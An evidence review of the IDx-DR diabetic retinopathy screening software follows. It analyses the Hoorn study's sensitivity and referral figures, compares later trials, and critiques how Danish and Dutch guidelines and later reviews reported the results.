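The comparison somewhat favors the specialists, because they helped set the standard. An outside specialist grading the same photographs would probably have scored lower than the three on the panel, though these figures don't show by how much.

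Specialists showed the same pattern in an earlier test of the software's predecessor. In *Automated analysis of retinal images for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy*, Abràmoff, Folk and colleagues compared three specialists' initial grades with their later consensus and found sensitivities of 71%, 80% and 91% and specificities of 95% to 100%. Working alone, specialists seem to overlook early disease fairly often but rarely refer a healthy person. The predecessor had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 59.4%, according to *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2021), so it missed fewer cases than any of the specialists but wrongly flagged about four in ten healthy people. In Hoorn, the newer software raised far fewer false alarms but no longer had the advantage in sensitivity, at least on the ICDR scale.

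### How many people a clinic would refer

If the software gave no result for any of the 517 people left out of the analysis, a clinic that followed the manufacturer's instructions would refer them all, along with the 164 people flagged. That would be 681 of 1,415 people, or 48%.

This is an upper limit, because the software could grade some of the photographs that the specialists rejected. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* gives separate figures for about 1,410 of the patients. The specialists accepted the photographs of 80.4% of them, and the software accepted those of 66.3%. The software therefore gave a result for about 935 people and no result for about 475. The 935 is about 37 more than the 898 in the analysis. Depending on how many of those 37 the software flagged, a clinic would refer between 45% and 48% of its patients.

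Human graders could not read the photographs of about 276 people. If a clinic referred all of them, and 8.1% of the rest had referable disease on the ICDR scale, it would refer about 26% of its patients. On the EURODIAB scale, it would refer about 22%. Using the software would roughly double the number of appointments, and about half of the people referred without a result would have photographs that the specialists could read but the software could not.

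Better photographs would reduce referrals more than better diagnosis would, because most of the extra appointments in Hoorn come from missing results. If staff repeated poor photographs and used dilating drops until 96% of patients had a result, as in the US trial, the clinic would refer about 21% of patients, assuming the software flagged the same share of those with a result as it did in Hoorn.

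### Does the conclusion follow?

Van der Heijden and colleagues concluded that automated grading is "a valid method" for detecting referable retinopathy and can be used in primary care, "decreasing the demand on ophthalmologists".

On the EURODIAB scale, the claim of validity is reasonable but is based on 22 cases. On the ICDR scale, it is hard to defend without qualification, because the software missed nearly a third of the people whom the panel considered referable. NIV argues that the software should be at least as sensitive as routine human grading, since nobody checks the patients it clears. In Hoorn it was about as sensitive as the weakest specialist. According to the guideline, the developers designed the software around the ICDR scale, so a reader cannot dismiss its lower sensitivity on that scale by saying it was the wrong one to use.

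Neither scale quite matches the Dutch rule on mild retinopathy in both eyes, so a Dutch grader might have referred some of the patients counted as the software's false alarms and might not have cleared some of those it was counted as clearing correctly.

The software's effect on demand for ophthalmologists depends on which part of their work it replaces. An ophthalmologist graded the photographs in *Prediction models for development of retinopathy in people with type 2 diabetes*. If that was normal practice in Hoorn, having ophthalmologists read only the photographs the software did not clear could roughly halve their reading, since it cleared 734 of the 1,415 people. NIV cites a similar saving for EyeArt in England, where 49.6% of 30,405 screening episodes still needed a human grader. If every flagged or ungraded patient goes straight to an appointment instead, the Hoorn figures suggest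 that demand would rise.

Newer evidence on other systems favours using software to sort photographs for human graders. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) found that most systems matched human graders at detecting more severe disease but were worse at recognising people with no disease. It found no British study of whether the software was good value for money.

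A human grader checking the software's results would also reject some of the 50 true cases it found on the ICDR scale. If the grader had the same sensitivity as the Hoorn specialists and made mistakes unrelated to the software's, between 32 and 46 of the 73 people would reach an eye doctor. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the cases the software finds tend to be easier for people to find too.

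## Later tests of the device and later uses of the study

### Five later tests

Researchers have tested IDx-DR many times since the Hoorn study, with very different results. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, reported the trial that led to the device's US authorization. The trial enrolled 900 people with no history of retinopathy. Verbraak, Abràmoff and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested the device in a primary care screening programme in Rotterdam. IDx funded that study, and four of the six Hoorn authors worked on it. Shah, Clarida and colleagues (2020) tested the device on photographs from 43 health centres in Valencia. According to Richtlijnendatabase, IDx also funded this study, and some of the researchers were IDx employees and shareholders.

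The two most recent studies come from Poland and Germany. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, a competing Dutch product. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested IDx-DR on inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg.

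| Study | Version | Setting | Reference standard | Share analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues | US version | Ten US primary care practices | Reading centre, using wide stereoscopic photographs | 819 of 900 people (91%) | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| Verbraak and colleagues | EU-2.1 | Dutch primary care screening | Rotterdam Study reading centre | 1,293 of 1,616 people (80%) | 79.4% | 93.8% |
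| Shah and colleagues | 2 | Spanish primary care screening | Three ophthalmologists, with another specialist settling disagreements | 2,680 of 3,531 examinations (76%) | 100% | 82% |
| Grzybowski and colleagues | Not stated | Polish diabetes clinics | Majority of three graders | 758 of 865 people (88%) | 99.3% | 69.0% |
| Hunfeld and colleagues | Not stated | German diabetes hospital | Eye examination through dilated pupils | 555 of 875 people (63%) | 94.4% (severe disease only) | 90.5% (severe disease only) |

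The first four rows show results for moderate or worse retinopathy, or macular oedema. The Karlsburg figures are for severe disease alone, so they are better compared with the other studies' results for vision-threatening retinopathy. In Rotterdam, sensitivity for vision-threatening retinopathy was 100% and specificity was 97.8%, but there were few such cases and the lower limit of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 77%.

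### Why the results differ

In the US trial, researchers scored the software on the same patients against two reference standards, which isolates the effect of the standard. Sensitivity fell from 87.2% to 85.9% when the reading centre's diagnosis took account of retinal scans as well as photographs. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, and the reading centre had recognised it in only six of them from photographs. The Hoorn specialists, who had no scans, probably missed some swelling as well.

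The Karlsburg researchers compared the software with an ophthalmologist's examination of the dilated eye and an ophthalmologist's reading of the photographs. The software graded 4.8% of patients too mildly compared with the examination and 0.9% compared with the photograph reading. In most of the cases that the software graded too mildly against the examination, the ophthalmologist reading the photographs had also chosen a milder grade than the examiner. Hunfeld and colleagues suggest that some of the damage lay outside the photographed area. Errors of this kind could not be detected with the Hoorn standard.

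The software also gave too severe a grade to 41.0% of patients compared with the eye examination and to 43.6% compared with the photographs, and the standard does not explain these errors.

Differences in the share of people analysed depend more on how staff took the photographs and whose eyes they photographed. The Karlsburg protocol, unlike the US one, ruled out both dilating drops and retakes after the software had rejected an image, and the software produced a result for 63% of patients. In Valencia, staff dilated every patient's pupils, but the software still rejected the photographs from 406 of 3,531 examinations. Practice also matters. In Karlsburg, 47% of one medical student's examinations were unusable on the first day and none were by the fourth, but the share rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

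When few people go without a result, referring them all has little effect on accuracy. In the US trial, 33 people had a reading-centre diagnosis but no result from the software, and ten of them had more-than-mild retinopathy. Counting all 33 as referrals raises the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 88.0% and lowers the specificity from 89.5% to 86.3%.

None of the five studies ran two versions of IDx-DR on the same photographs, so they cannot show how a change of version affected the results. In the first four rows of the table, specificity tends to fall as sensitivity rises, as it would if the studies used different cut-offs. The Valencia result is also very close to the one IDx reported for the more sensitive setting in its manual. However, it is unclear which setting each study used, and the patients and graders also differed.

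A different cut-off cannot explain the Hoorn result on the ICDR scale, because its 68% sensitivity and 86% specificity are both lower than in Rotterdam and in the US trial. The Rotterdam study is the closest comparison, since its patients also had type 2 diabetes, their mean age was 63, and staff took the same two photographs of each eye. Chance could account for the difference in sensitivity between Hoorn and Rotterdam, because the confidence intervals overlap, but the intervals for specificity do not overlap. The Rotterdam study used a different version of the device, different graders, and dilating drops where necessary, and the published figures are not enough to separate the effects of these three differences.

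In Hoorn, the software also gave the vision-threatening label to only 62% to 64% of the people who should have had it, whereas in Karlsburg it missed the severe label in two of about 36. If its true sensitivity were 94%, as in Karlsburg, five or more misses among 14 people would occur in about one study in 1,000. Small numbers, the guideline's suggested explanation, are therefore a weak explanation for the Hoorn figure unless the software, the photographs or the specialists' labels also differed. The US trial's 97% sensitivity for vision-threatening disease is not comparable, because the trial counted any positive result as correct.

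The comparison with RetCAD used the same patients, photographs and standard for both products. IDx-DR found 141 of 142 people with referable disease and wrongly flagged 191 of the other 616. RetCAD found 127 and wrongly flagged 32. IDx-DR thus found 14 more cases but raised 159 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra case. All the photographs had already passed IDx-DR's quality check, so the study could not compare how the two products handle poor-quality photographs.

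Grzybowski and colleagues split the grading between a Polish and an Indian team. Their figures imply that the Polish team found referable disease in about 8% of its patients and the Indian team in about 26%, but that IDx-DR's specificity was close to 69% in both groups. An earlier comparison with another product, Medios, in 807 Polish patients gave IDx-DR almost the same result, with 99% sensitivity and 68% specificity. The high rate of false alarms is therefore unlikely to come from one unusually lenient team of graders. It could come from the version of IDx-DR or its cut-off, but the paper gives the version as "vx.y.z", apparently a placeholder.

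### The Danish dispute

European specialists disagreed about whether software of this kind was ready. In *Evidence-based Danish guidelines for screening of diabetic retinopathy*, Grauslund, Andersen and colleagues (2018) advised against including it in the national programme for the time being. They judged that older programs, which search for individual lesions, were sensitive enough but had a specificity of only 50% to 69%. They found the sensitivity and specificity of newer deep-learning systems impressive, but said these systems still needed validation in ordinary screening. Many also used only one photograph per eye, taken without pupil-dilating drops, whereas the Danish specialists wanted at least two, preferably taken with drops.

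The Hoorn study, published in the same journal earlier that year, was relevant to both objections because it tested the software on people in routine care with two photographs per eye. Grauslund and colleagues did not cite it. It would hardly have changed their advice, because Hoorn staff did not routinely use drops and the Danish guideline recommends the ICDR scale, on which the software did worse.

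The meaning of "referable" also depends on the country. Under the Danish version of the ICDR scale, an eye with only microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages has mild retinopathy. Danish patients with moderate retinopathy and no macular oedema normally return for screening after 6 to 24 months, while those with proliferative disease or the more serious form of macular oedema are referred. In Denmark, many of the 73 people whom the Hoorn specialists considered referable on the ICDR scale would have had another screening appointment instead of being referred.

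In September 2019, Verbraak, Schmidt‐Erfurth and colleagues replied in *Is automated screening for diabetic retinopathy indeed not yet ready* that the devices were ready. The five signatories included Grzybowski, who later led the RetCAD comparison, and Abràmoff. They based their argument on four studies: the US trial, the Rotterdam study and two tests of other systems. Three of the four used two photographs per eye. They argued that the studies covered many ethnic groups and a realistic range of disease, so the devices could reliably screen "any population studied appropriately".

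This goes further than the evidence. In Rotterdam the software missed about one in five people with more-than-mild retinopathy, and good results in several populations do not guarantee the same accuracy in another. The signatories also quoted a later review as support, but in it Grauslund and co-authors wrote only that automated grading "could be feasible" in real-world screening.

The letter does not cite the Hoorn study, although Verbraak and Abràmoff co-authored it. The Rotterdam study was newer and used an independent reading centre, which were reasons to prefer it. But omitting Hoorn left Danish readers without the least favourable result for the device on the scale their own guideline recommends. The Danish specialists responded in March 2020 with *Reply* (Grauslund, Andersen and colleagues, 2020).

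### The Dutch guideline of 2023

The Dutch guideline draws more on the Hoorn study. Its working group included ophthalmologists, a family doctor, a paediatrician, an optometrist and a patient representative. The guideline's summary, published by Richtlijnendatabase, gives the sensitivity of IDx-DR for referable retinopathy as 91% to 100%, with moderate certainty.

The 91% is the Hoorn result on the EURODIAB scale. The 68% on the ICDR scale appears in the guideline's evidence table but not in the summary. According to a note below the table, where a study reported several scores, the table gives the best one. The Hoorn row gives both, so the working group seems to have applied this rule when it wrote the summary. The other ranges follow the same pattern. The AUC range leaves out 0.87, and the range for vision-threatening disease starts at 64% instead of 62%. The note covers all the products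 in the table, so the rule did not favour IDx-DR in particular. It is still a poor rule for a range, because readers will take the lower end as a cautious estimate.

The range also omits the sensitivities of 79% from Rotterdam and 87% from the US trial, which belong in it by the guideline's own definition of referable retinopathy. The working group lists more-than-mild retinopathy separately and wrongly explains it as "mild to moderate DR", though the term excludes mild disease and includes the severe grades. The summary names five sources, but its sensitivities come from only three: the 2016 laboratory test, the Valencia study and the higher of the two Hoorn results. With all the results included, sensitivity would range from 68% to 100% and specificity from 82% to 94%.

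The working group also cites Hoorn for its statement that human graders are less sensitive than software. That statement rests on a comparison of the graders' ICDR scores with the software's EURODIAB result. The comparison matters because Hoorn was the only study in the review that the working group credited with figures for human graders in a clinical setting. From the literature as a whole, the group concluded that certified software is at least as sensitive as human screening.

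Other evidence points the same way, but only indirectly. In a Taiwanese study in the guideline's table, VeriSee detected 89% of referable cases and individual ophthalmologists detected 71%. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The Taiwanese study tested a different product and the other three a different kind of examination, so none of them shows that IDx-DR would find more disease than a Dutch grader looking at the same photographs.

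The working group views the software's sensitivity favourably but recommends that a human grader review every positive result before the patient goes to an ophthalmologist, mainly because of concern about false alarms. EyeArt had a specificity of only 54% in everyday English screening and flagged 32% of people with neither retinopathy nor macular disease. The working group accepts that adding human review saves less on graders than replacing them fully would. It also notes that the London study by Tufail and colleagues found this approach less cost-effective, though that study did not include IDx-DR.

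Later results support the advice. In the Polish study, 191 of the 332 people whom IDx-DR flagged did not have referable disease, and a second reader could have spared many of them an appointment. Hunfeld and colleagues likewise conclude that a physician should continue to supervise the software, especially because of false positives. However, the recommended check cannot correct the software's missed cases, and the summary leaves out the low sensitivity figures that reflect them.

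Manon van Hecke, the ophthalmologist who chaired the working group, was a co-author of the Hoorn study. The published declarations list no interests for Van Hecke and do not mention the co-authorship. These facts do not show that the connection influenced the guideline.

### The guideline and the certificate since 2023

In January 2026, the module still listed 20 January 2023 as the date of both its publication and its last review. The working group had searched the literature only up to September 2020, so the module does not reflect the Polish and German results.

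The advice to choose a system certified under the new Medical Device Regulation was hard to reconcile with the working group's preference for IDx-DR or EyeArt, neither of which had that certification at the time. In March 2023 the European Union extended the regulation's transition period, which allowed devices of this class to stay on sale until the end of 2028 under certain conditions.

IDx-DR was still on the European market in October 2025, as one of at least 13 CE-marked systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy. In January 2026, Hunfeld and colleagues described it as a class IIa device, the same class as in 2013. Neither fact shows whether it has a certificate under the new regulation, because a device can keep its CE mark during the transition to it. A clinic that wants to follow the Dutch advice would need to ask the manufacturer for the current certificate.

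### The two sensitivities in later reviews

*IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Savoy, 2020) is a short assessment for American family doctors. It cites the Hoorn study only as one of several earlier studies and gives neither of its sensitivity figures. Savoy relies on the US trial for evidence of accuracy, a reasonable choice for American readers because that trial tested the authorized version against a stronger standard. Savoy calls the software reliable but warns that it may be too expensive for many practices and that nobody knows whether it prevents vision loss.

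Two details in the assessment could mislead a family doctor. Almost a quarter of the people in the trial needed dilating drops before the software could give a result, although Savoy writes that the examination does not require dilation. The PPV of 73% applies to a population in which 24% of patients have the disease, as in the trial. If 8.1% had it, as in Hoorn on the ICDR scale, the trial's sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 45%.

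*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) gives both Hoorn sensitivities and names the scale for each, which the Dutch summary does not do. It describes the 91% as part of a "strong diagnostic performance" and does not comment on the 68%. It argues that AUC values of 0.87 to 0.94 support using the device in primary care to reduce unnecessary referrals. An AUC cannot show that, because a clinic uses a single cut-off, and the number of referrals also depends on how many patients get no result and whether a human checks the positives.
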